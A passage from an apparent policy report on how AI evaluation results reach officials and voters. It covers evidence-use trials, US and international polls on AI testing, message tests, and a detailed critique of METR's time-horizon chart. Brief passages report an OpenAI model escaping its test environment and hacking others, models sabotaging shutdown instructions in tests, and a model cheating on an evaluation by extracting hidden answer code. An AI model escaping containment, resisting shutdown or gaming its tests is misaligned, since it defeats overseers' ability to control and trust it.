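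Most of these trials compared one format with another, so finding no difference does not mean that officials ignore summaries. A Kenyan trial did compare a short, layered summary with the full review alone. Its 77 participants, health professionals with policy roles, found the summary more accessible but did not answer more questions correctly with it.

Better design sometimes greatly improved understanding. In one trial with 290 health professionals, guideline developers and researchers, redesigning a table of review results raised the share who could correctly work out the difference in risk between two treatments by 63 percentage points. But these participants use or produce such reviews at work, and another trial found that changes to a similar table had little effect.

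In a US trial, 291 state legislators, legislative staff and senior administrators each received one of four leaflets on breast cancer screening. On average, they said they were about as likely to use the leaflets based on data as those based on stories. But legislators and staff had opposite preferences. On a five-point scale, legislators rated their likelihood of using the leaflet with state-level data at 4.1 and the story version at 3.1, while staff rated theirs at 2.5 and 3.4.

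The groups were small and only 35% of those approached responded, so this reversal could be partly due to chance. If it is real, stories and expert information may have drawn similar numbers of clicks in the AI email trial because they appealed to different people in the same office.

In Canada, researchers tested emailed summaries on child obesity with 108 public health departments. Staff who received the emails did not report using research more in planning, but their departments went on to run more of the recommended policies and programmes (an average increase of 1.67, 95% CI 0.37 to 2.97). Departments that also had an adviser to help them use the research showed no such increase. There is no obvious reason why extra help would cancel the benefit, so the positive result may be due to chance.

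Another trial, which sent policy briefs to 807 people who work in or follow international development, is more relevant to a new subject such as AI. The briefs hardly changed the minds of readers who already had a view on the strength of the evidence, but more readers had a view afterwards. Half of the participants dropped out before the first follow-up, which weakens the result. Still, the trial suggests that evaluations may have more influence on officials who have not yet taken a position on AI.

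### How far these results apply to AI

Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they were cheap, easy to introduce and not obviously controversial. A law requiring outside tests of advanced AI models is different in almost every respect:

| | Reminder letters in Brazil | A law requiring outside AI tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A mayor with control over local tax collection | A majority of legislators, usually with a governor or president |
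| Cost | Low | Companies have to pay for tests, and the government needs staff to enforce the law |
| Likely opponents | Few | Companies that would have to comply, and politicians opposed to regulation |
| What the evidence shows | That the policy works | What a model can do or how it behaves |
| Who presents it | A trusted association of municipalities, with university researchers | Often the company that made the model |

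The kind of evidence may matter as much as the cost. The mayors learned that a particular policy increased tax payments, and they received a template for carrying it out. An AI evaluation might show that a model can help someone break into a computer network, but it does not show whether a licence, a fine or a testing requirement would prevent this, so a legislator could accept the result and still have no reason to prefer one bill to another.

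The Brazilian result is therefore most likely to carry over to small decisions that one official controls. For example, a city's head of procurement could start asking chatbot suppliers for independent test results. A 45-minute briefing that explains why the tests matter and provides a contract clause to copy would resemble the session for mayors. The trial gives much less reason to expect that a briefing would get a contested bill through a legislature.

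Neglect of uncertainty probably extends to a wider range of decisions, because it does not depend on political disagreement and appeared among researchers as well as officials. AI reports may make it worse, since they often give a score without an uncertainty interval or a sample size.

Motivated reasoning probably applies to AI too, but its strength will depend on how firmly officials have taken sides. Danish councillors had argued about private provision for years. Many US legislators have no comparable history with AI evaluations, and some may read a test result fairly because they don't yet know which answer suits their party. That would change if the parties began to disagree about AI regulation as predictably as they do about taxes. Legislators would then be harder to persuade with the same results, and a longer report would not necessarily help.

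## Opinion surveys and message tests on AI safety results

Politicians also respond to voters, so an AI test result could influence policy by changing public opinion. In recent polls, most Americans say they want companies to test their models and publish the results. Researchers have also tested whether new information about AI changes what people want from government, but they have mostly used material such as political statements rather than test results.

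### Support for publishing test results

In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 US adults, 89% supported requiring AI companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. The same share supported requiring an independent review before release, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system. The parties barely differed, with support for publication at 90% among Democrats and 88% among Republicans, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

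The apparent lack of an option for unsure respondents probably raised these figures. The four published answers on disclosure, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", add up to 100%. On two other questions in the survey that had such an option, about a third of respondents said they were unsure. But even if a third of all respondents had no real opinion on disclosure and chose "support" anyway, supporters of publication would still outnumber opponents by 56% to 11%.

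Outside checks rank lower when people have to set priorities. Anthropic (2026) commissioned a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025 and asked what should happen to ensure that AI benefits humanity. Of the respondents, 47% included making companies legally liable for harm in their top three choices, 44% included putting safety before growth, and 29% included independent watchdogs with real power.

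People who want companies to publish test results may not read or understand them. Like the local officials who favoured audits, they can reasonably support publication so that experts can check the results. Those who don't read the results would learn about them second-hand, if at all.

Other surveys suggest that many people would struggle with the reports. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, Germany and Italy how language models such as ChatGPT work, and offered a chance of a small payment for the right answer. Only 24% chose the correct answer, "prediction techniques", from three options, fewer than the 33% expected from guessing. Many thought the models follow predefined rules or replicate the human brain.

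People may understand a problem without knowing the technical term for it. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 47% of respondents had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate", but 66% knew that it can give a wrong answer even when asked for a fact. People who understood a fairness rule less well also tended to object to it less, so high approval is not evidence of understanding.

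### Whom people trust to judge safety

Verasight ran its survey during a public dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model. It asked people whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe. Thirty percent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

Verasight reports this as Americans trusting the government twice as much as Anthropic, but that describes only the minority of respondents who took a side. The answers may also reflect opinions of the Trump administration, because Republicans favoured the government by 38% to 9%, a wider margin than in the full sample.

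When Anthropic asked whom people trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, 43% trusted independent experts. The federal government and international bodies each got 20%, state and local government 19%, and AI companies 15%. Anthropic has a stake in the subject and has proposed mandatory independent testing of advanced models, but it would have little reason to fabricate a result that ranks AI companies last. Brundage and colleagues also cite polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to both company self-assessment and direct government testing.

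*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports less clear results from a survey of 2,000 US adults in spring 2025. Asked how important it was to monitor the most capable AI systems, 78% answered six or higher on a ten-point scale. But the most common answer to whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues interpret this answer as having no opinion, although it could equally mean distrust of every option. Among people who chose one of the proposed arrangements, more than half picked a public-private or multinational partnership.

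These surveys asked about different tasks. Someone might trust an independent laboratory to test a model but not to run one, or trust the government to block a release but not to interpret the results. None of the surveys showed people the same test result attributed to different organisations, which would show more directly whose results they believe.

### How the AI Policy Institute asked about testing

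The AI Policy Institute, a US polling and research organisation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 through online panels that people choose to join. Its questions covered testing and review in detail but did not ask whether companies should publish their test results. The full wording in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) makes it possible to see what respondents were choosing between:

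| What the question offered | For testing or regulation | Against, or for the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required safety measures or no regulation of AI systems | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| A bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| Required or voluntary government review before release | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | 18% |

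The AI Policy Institute describes its research as independent, but it also uses its polls to press for regulation. In *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), its press release about earlier polls, a spokesperson says voters are deeply concerned about AI and "want lawmakers to act". This advocacy is a reason to look closely at the poll questions, though it does not make the figures wrong.

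The question behind the 78% is the most one-sided of the four. It describes the required measures as preventing AI from being used to make bioweapons and from evading human control. The alternative would place all responsibility for illegal activity on users, and the question gives no reason to prefer it. The AI Policy Institute writes in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the published wording of this one contains none.

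Another item asked whether people agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. Eighty-four percent agreed, but they had heard only one side and had to accept or reject both claims together.

The questions about the bill and government testing are fairer, because each includes an argument from supporters and one from critics. In the question about the bill, supporters say that testing would prevent large-scale harm, while critics say it would slow innovation and give the government too much control. Majorities still favoured testing on both questions. The 12-point gap between them is not due to wording alone, because companies run the tests in one question and the government runs them in the other.

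The poll's data-centre questions isolate the effect of the alternatives better. When the alternative was to allow data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% of respondents preferred to ban new ones in their community. Only 38% preferred the identically worded ban when the alternative included safety and transparency rules. A politician who quoted either figure as "support for a ban" would leave out the alternative, which accounts for the difference.

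The survey also showed respondents no evaluation results. In its report, the institute explains its question about a guaranteed "off switch" by citing controlled tests in which models sabotaged instructions to shut down. The survey did not mention those tests, so the 86% of respondents who wanted an off switch were not responding to them.

### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

In ordinary polls, people can support every safety measure without giving anything up. A conjoint experiment makes them choose between packages, so they have to weigh one feature against another. Researchers choose each package's features at random, show people two packages at a time and record which one they prefer. They can then estimate how much each feature matters, because the other features balance out over thousands of choices.

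Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each package was a hypothetical proposal for regulating AI, with three features:

- its aim, which was either innovation or safety;
- who would be in charge, either government or technology companies;
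- whether it would operate nationally or internationally.

Participants read a balanced account of the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, then compared proposals for each area. They chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, roughly 56% to 44%.

This gap probably understates how often people choose safety when the two proposals have different aims. If the researchers drew each feature independently, both proposals would have the same aim in about half of the pairs, and those pairs cannot show which aim people prefer. In the other half, people would have chosen safety about 62% of the time.

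The other features mattered much less. Participants preferred government regulation to company regulation, and international to national regulation, by only about 3 points each. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and in China it was not statistically significant. Brazilians slightly preferred regulation by technology companies, while Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules.

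Most people in the conjoint therefore favoured safety, but by a smaller margin than the American polls might suggest. The AI Policy Institute found that 69% preferred focusing on safety review and 19% on AI opportunity, though its question described the review as a check for cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. The two results are not directly comparable, since the poll surveyed American voters and the conjoint combined seven countries.

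The conjoint experiment did not include testing, audits or publication among its features, so it cannot show how much people value them. Participants who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety, but Lundgren and Tallberg did not change anyone's view of the risk, and people who already worry about AI may differ in other ways from those who don't. The correlation therefore does not establish that an alarming test result would increase support for regulation.

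### What political statements changed

In October and November 2024, Battiston and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to test whether political messages change attitudes to AI policy. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read one of three statements by a fictitious politician about AI and automation:

- an optimistic statement, which predicted higher productivity and new jobs;
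- a pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions;
- a balanced statement, which combined the two and called the future uncertain.

Participants had to answer questions about their statement correctly before they could continue. They then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign one of three petitions, each matching one of the statements. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The statements changed these shares as follows, in percentage points:

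| Statement | Politicians should intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement persuaded about one person in 15 that politicians should act, but it did not make people more willing to sign a petition. Only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced "mobilization potential", although the paper's subtitle attributes this effect to politicising AI in general.

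Few people followed through on their intentions. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% signed one on Change.org. The polling company allowed the link only at the end of the survey, which may have lowered the number. Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment measured the statements' effect on intentions but not on signing.

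When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no significant differences in policy views between the groups. With roughly 750 people in each group, the follow-up would probably have detected the pessimistic statement's original effect, but it could easily have missed a remaining effect of 2 or 3 points. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump won the US election and the German government collapsed.

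A test result might have a more lasting effect than a politician's prediction. Battiston and colleagues cite earlier research in which factual information had longer-lasting effects than messages that only bring an issue to mind. But their own participants had to show they understood a short text about jobs, a subject most people care about. A voter who glimpses a headline about a benchmark will usually take in much less.

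### A real incident in message tests

Campaigns often test messages with dial tests, in which participants turn a dial or move a slider to register their reactions as they listen. Researchers can see which sentences participants like and then ask why in a group discussion. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of such tests on AI risk, in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The published summary does not name a client or funder.

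The July script cited warnings by the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei about catastrophic risk. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its restricted test environment and hacked others. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. According to the firm, risks that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed real.

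A concrete event may well be more persuasive than a chief executive's warning, particularly to people who distrust the executive. But the tests cannot show that the incident caused the change, because Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script. The new version, for example, acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and called AI dehumanising instead of saying it makes people "dumber". News coverage between the rounds could also have affected responses, even among people who had missed this particular story.

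The summary gives no scores or number of participants, so there is no effect size to report. People in focus groups also hear each other's reactions, and one horrified participant can influence the rest. Dial tests and focus groups help identify which words confuse people and what objections they raise. To measure persuasion, Engagious would need to randomly assign a larger sample to scripts that differed only in the passage about the incident.

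It is also unclear whether making catastrophe seem more plausible would increase support for regulation. In the July round, participants backed all six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The incident may have changed how they saw the danger more than what they wanted the government to do.

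Engagious was looking for an effective argument for safety rules, and its summary recommends one. It also tested an optimistic script that argued against regulation and found the arguments weak, but a group opposed to regulation might have written a better script.

### Whether test results change public opinion

A limited search found no survey experiment that showed people an actual AI evaluation or audit result and measured its effect on their political attitudes, so there is no estimate of how large such an effect would be or how long it would last. Related experiments have varied whether a company is audited or who audits it, rather than what the auditor finds.

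Loffredo, in *What effect do audits have on voter confidence*, concludes that who conducts an election audit, and how, matters more to voters than what the audit finds. An AI audit might similarly reassure people just because it took place, even if the auditor reported serious problems. The comparison is imperfect because voters know what it means to count ballots correctly, but few people know what a good result on an AI safety test looks like.

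The messenger can also affect support for an AI policy. Verasight asked about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund, and told a random subset of respondents that it came from Senator Bernie Sanders. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it. Chance could account for that difference, but the drop among Republicans was larger, from 59% to 48%. Republicans might react similarly to a test result they first hear about from a Democratic politician.

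The largest reported change in attitudes comes from a study with a much weaker design. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. People who knew less about the subject tended to change their estimates more. But people who attend a talk on AI risk are already interested, and some may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. The survey also did not measure their views months later.

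Long-running polls show little sign that published tests have changed overall public opinion. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. The share has stayed between 50% and 52% since, while developers have published ever longer safety reports. Other influences, such as people finding AI useful, could still have cancelled out an effect of the reports.

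The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a shorter period, but most of its respondents answered both waves of the survey. In April 2026, between the two waves, Anthropic gave only a group of vetted partners access to Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. The share of Americans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65% in February and March and 68% in June and July. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 7, so a modest increase is possible but a large one is unlikely.

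Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%. Opinions about AI can therefore change quickly, perhaps more easily when people expect consequences near their homes.

Even people who believe that AI is extremely dangerous may not base their vote on it. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title overstates the result, because someone can care about AI and still put the cost of living and health care first. But a politician who ignored a worrying test result would probably lose few votes from people with those priorities.

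## How METR's time-horizon chart was read and misread

The time-horizon chart has reached far more people than most AI test results. The chart, made by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, plots each AI model's release date against the length of the software tasks the model can complete. The points rise exponentially, and researchers, investors, journalists and campaigners have all used them to argue about how fast AI is advancing. Because so many people have seen the chart, it is a good case study of how readers interpret AI test results.

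### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, at which the model should succeed half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, calculated it in four steps:

1. They timed people. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempted the tasks, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt.
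2. They gave the same tasks to an AI model, about eight times each, and recorded each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. They fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to show how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. They read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The original suite had 170 tasks. One of the shortest, at three seconds, was to pick out the shell script from a list of four files. One of the longer ones, at eight hours, was to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. The researchers had no human completion times for 21 tasks, so they used their own estimates.

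The formula for the curve is:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*β* × (log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* is how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the time horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the probability is 1/2.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, which was four to six times shorter than the time horizon. For a model with a time horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes, the curve predicts a 92% chance of success on a 15-minute task, 77% on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 23% on a 16-hour task.

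Time horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. On average they doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### What a headline about Claude Opus 4.5 would lose

In late 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A headline such as "AI can now do nearly five hours of work" would leave out this range, whose upper end is about 11 times its lower end. In a clarification METR published in January 2026, Thomas Kwa, the time-horizon paper's first author, wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

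The interval is so wide because METR had too few hard tasks. Only 14 tasks in the original suite took people eight hours or more, so adding or removing a few could move the point where the curve crosses 50%.

A headline would also exaggerate how clearly one model beats another. METR had estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released shortly before Opus 4.5, at 162 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes. The best estimate for Opus 4.5 is 78% higher, but its interval covers most of the older model's. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this overlap suggests, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises the estimates for both models. Even so, Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

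METR's estimates changed within months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 of at least eight hours. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the one for an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

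A journalist could keep most of this uncertainty by writing "about five hours, but possibly as little as two or as much as twenty". METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max put the range before the best estimate, which makes the estimate harder to quote alone. Mentioning the 14 long tasks might help even more, since the officials and researchers in Vivalt and Coville's study responded more to a sample size than to an interval.

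### When models outgrew the tasks

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time-horizon estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the expanded task suite as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned on the chart's web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

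Cheating also made time horizons harder to estimate. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time-horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts, so a single figure would have reflected those choices as well as the model's ability.

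METR published new results on November 20, 2026, using much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

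The new suite therefore extends the range for tasks a computer can check, but progress on tasks that require judgment is harder to chart. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. However, newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

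### Mistakes by readers

In February 2026, MIT Technology Review published Grace Huckins's article *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*. According to the journalist Derek Thompson, METR's Sydney Von Arx told Huckins that people over-interpret the chart in several ways. The article also quotes the computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who doubted that a task is necessarily harder because it takes longer. METR later recommended the article as "particularly nuanced".

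The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not by how long the AI runs. The most basic mistake is to read it as the length of time an AI can work alone. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a five-hour time horizon might finish a task that takes people five hours in 40 minutes, or spend all night on another of the same length and fail.

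Donahue (2026) explains this correctly in the text of *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, but someone who saw only the title would get the wrong idea.

Kwa's clarification and the answers to common questions on METR's web page correct several other mistakes:

| Mistake | Correction |
|---|---|
| A model can do every task up to its time horizon. | It fails about half the time at that length, and sometimes on shorter tasks. |
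| It has an even chance on each task of that length. | On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. |
| The figure covers all intellectual work. | The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. |
| An eight-hour time horizon means that AI can do a professional's daily work. | The tasks are self-contained, and the human times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer. |
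| Doubling the time horizon doubles how much work AI can take over. | The remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix. |
| Solving 1,000 one-hour problems is a 1,000-hour task. | It is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. |

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other tasks. According to Kwa, time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were bad at perceiving what was on the screen. A five-hour time horizon on software could correspond to only three to eight minutes on such tasks.

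News reports often simplify the trend too. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that, according to METR, AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had made the narrower claim that the length of certain tasks AI could complete was doubling. Newsroom America and Faisal both wrote that the original chart showed task length doubling about every four months, but the original estimate was seven. Four months is closer to METR's January 2026 estimate of 131 days for models released since 2023.

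Specialists also drop important qualifications. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* says the figure is based on the "longest task that the model can complete", but a model can complete tasks much longer than its time horizon and fail shorter ones. *The latest AI scaling graph*, from Gary Marcus's newsletter, criticized people on social media for applying a result about software to tasks in general.

METR is partly to blame for the misreadings. In its original announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR recommended measuring "the length of tasks that models can complete", which leaves out both the 50% success rate and the restriction to certain kinds of work. The title did not mention software either, though the paper's title now does.

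These examples show that some people make such mistakes, but not how many. To find out, a researcher could show people the chart and ask how long a model with a five-hour time horizon would take to finish a five-hour task. The correct answer is that the chart does not show this. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, people often failed to give that kind of answer when it was correct.

### Witkin's case against the measurement

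Even a reader who understands the chart could reach the wrong conclusion if the underlying measurements are bad. In the Transformer article *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the measurements are too bad for anyone to draw meaningful conclusions from the chart.

The argument is strongest on the measurements of how long tasks take people. Most tasks longer than a minute came from a collection called HCAST, and METR had only about three successful human attempts for each. It recruited participants mainly through its employees' professional networks. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people doing 5- to 15-minute tasks spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

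The participants were also new to the work. On a small set of real problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that METR lists at five hours might take someone familiar with the code an hour or less, so an AI that completed it would save a company much less than five hours of that person's time.

Defenders of the trend often argue that it would hold if every human time were too long by the same factor. Witkin replies that the errors are probably uneven, because expertise saves little time on a very short task but may save hours on a long one. Suppose an expert needs one minute for a one-minute task but only one hour for a five-hour task. Going from one minute to five hours takes 8.2 doublings, but going to one hour takes only 5.9, so a doubling time of seven months would become nearly ten months.

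Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data. About a third of HCAST tasks had public solutions, and Witkin estimates a similar share among the groups of tasks used for the chart. If newer models memorised more of these solutions than older ones, progress would look faster than it was. METR's confidence intervals do not account for this or for uncertainty in the human times.

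Witkin's objection that METR's hourly pay gave participants a reason to work slowly is less convincing. METR also paid a bonus for success and a larger one to whoever finished a task fastest. On a task that took four hours on average, someone paid $80 an hour could earn another $80 by taking an extra hour, but would risk losing a $320 speed bonus. About three people succeeded at each task, so many participants had a realistic chance of winning that bonus.

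### METR's answers and later checks

Witkin notes that METR did not comment before the article was published. Kwa's clarification and METR's web page still answer many of the objections Witkin raises, though neither mentions Witkin.

METR's main answer on expertise is that its human times are meant to represent newcomers to a project, because the AI also starts without knowing it. When Kwa and colleagues tested models on METR's own code, the results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. This is a good defence of the time horizon as a measure of difficulty for a newcomer, but it does not support the claim that AI can replace five hours of an experienced employee's work.

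The human times may also sometimes be too short. METR counted only successful attempts, even though someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* raises the possibility that METR's estimates are too low. Kwa thinks including failures would increase the measured task lengths, although participants often failed for irrelevant reasons.

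Kwa argues that errors in the human times have little effect on the doubling time, because the tasks vary in length by a factor of roughly 10,000. If every time horizon were ten times too long, models would reach any given length 3.3 doublings later than the chart suggests, or about two years later at seven months per doubling. But Kwa acknowledges a colleague's point that most of the longer tasks have no human times, and that systematic errors there could distort the estimated acceleration in 2025.

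A later analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports Kwa on the trend and Witkin on individual models. It recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The intervals around individual time horizons widened by 14%, whereas Witkin had expected the uncertainty in the human times to be enormous. Including failed attempts raised time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

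The analysis could not rule out every uneven error. For example, the doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger participants. Kwa's clarification also did not address leaked solutions. But the large increase since 2019 remains under every error that anyone has been able to test, so the claim that the chart supports no meaningful conclusions goes too far.

It is harder to tell whether success on METR's tasks predicts success at work. Witkin points out that no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which had more of the complications of real work. But Kwa and colleagues found that models were improving at a similar rate on both halves.

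More recent evidence suggests a large gap between models' results on METR's tasks and their performance on real work. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's results. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the difference may come from the extrapolation, which used scores from another index, so these ratios do not measure the error in METR's own results.

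In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

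Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that equal steps on the chart need not represent equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that every existing measure of AI capability has this problem. If so, readers of the chart can accurately say that time horizons are growing exponentially, but they need further evidence to say that AI is improving exponentially.

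### How people in politics have used the chart

Nguyen and Fithian write that the chart helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. This is the clearest available link between the chart and a legislator, but it is one sentence in a statistics paper and concerns only advocacy. They do not trace how the chart affected Sanders's position, and he could have supported a slowdown for other reasons, such as concern about jobs.

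According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which experts write to inform governments. Bengio chairs that report, so his advocacy and the report's use of the chart are not fully independent signs of the chart's influence. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, has also used the chart in calling for government safeguards.

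Evaluators also use the figure to judge risk. METR considered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement partly because its time horizon was in line with the existing trend. This use is closer to decision-making than a citation in a report is, but METR made the judgment, not a government.

A limited search found no law or government decision that resulted from the chart, but it did not cover official records systematically. A citation shows that someone considered the chart useful for making a point. Showing that the chart influenced policy would require more evidence, such as earlier drafts of a bill or interviews with officials who changed their position after a briefing. A legal threshold defined in hours of human work would also be a strong sign that METR's method had shaped the policy, though not necessarily that the trend in the chart had.

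### Whether measuring has led to enough action

Some people in AI safety argue that measuring general capabilities has not led to enough action to reduce risk, and may have made the problem worse. The chart shows that models are improving quickly, but not what to do about it. Investors can immediately put more money into AI, while governments first have to agree on a policy. In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's work and wrote that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of AI agents on long tasks.

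People who hold this view would rather have evaluators spend more time on tests that imply a particular remedy. For example, if a test shows that humans cannot reliably monitor a model, the developer knows to make the model easier to monitor. A time horizon of 12 hours does not imply any such change.

One weakness of the argument is that a quotation from an investor is no better evidence of influence than one from a senator. Sequoia had other reasons to invest in AI. Developers can also test their own models before release, so outsiders probably learn more from a public chart than the companies do. Safety researchers also use time horizons, for instance to judge which dangerous tasks a model might soon be able to do.

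Besides using the time-horizon chart, METR has examined evidence from inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

It may also be too early to judge what the chart has achieved. Nguyen and Fithian mention Steinhardt's comparison with the Keeling Curve, a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide that helped shape climate strategy. Those measurements began in 1958, but countries did not adopt the UN climate convention until 1992. So the lack of a law based on METR's chart after less than two years is weak evidence that the chart cannot influence policy. But even a few years' delay would matter much more for AI if time horizons kept doubling every few months.

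## What laws requiring publication have produced

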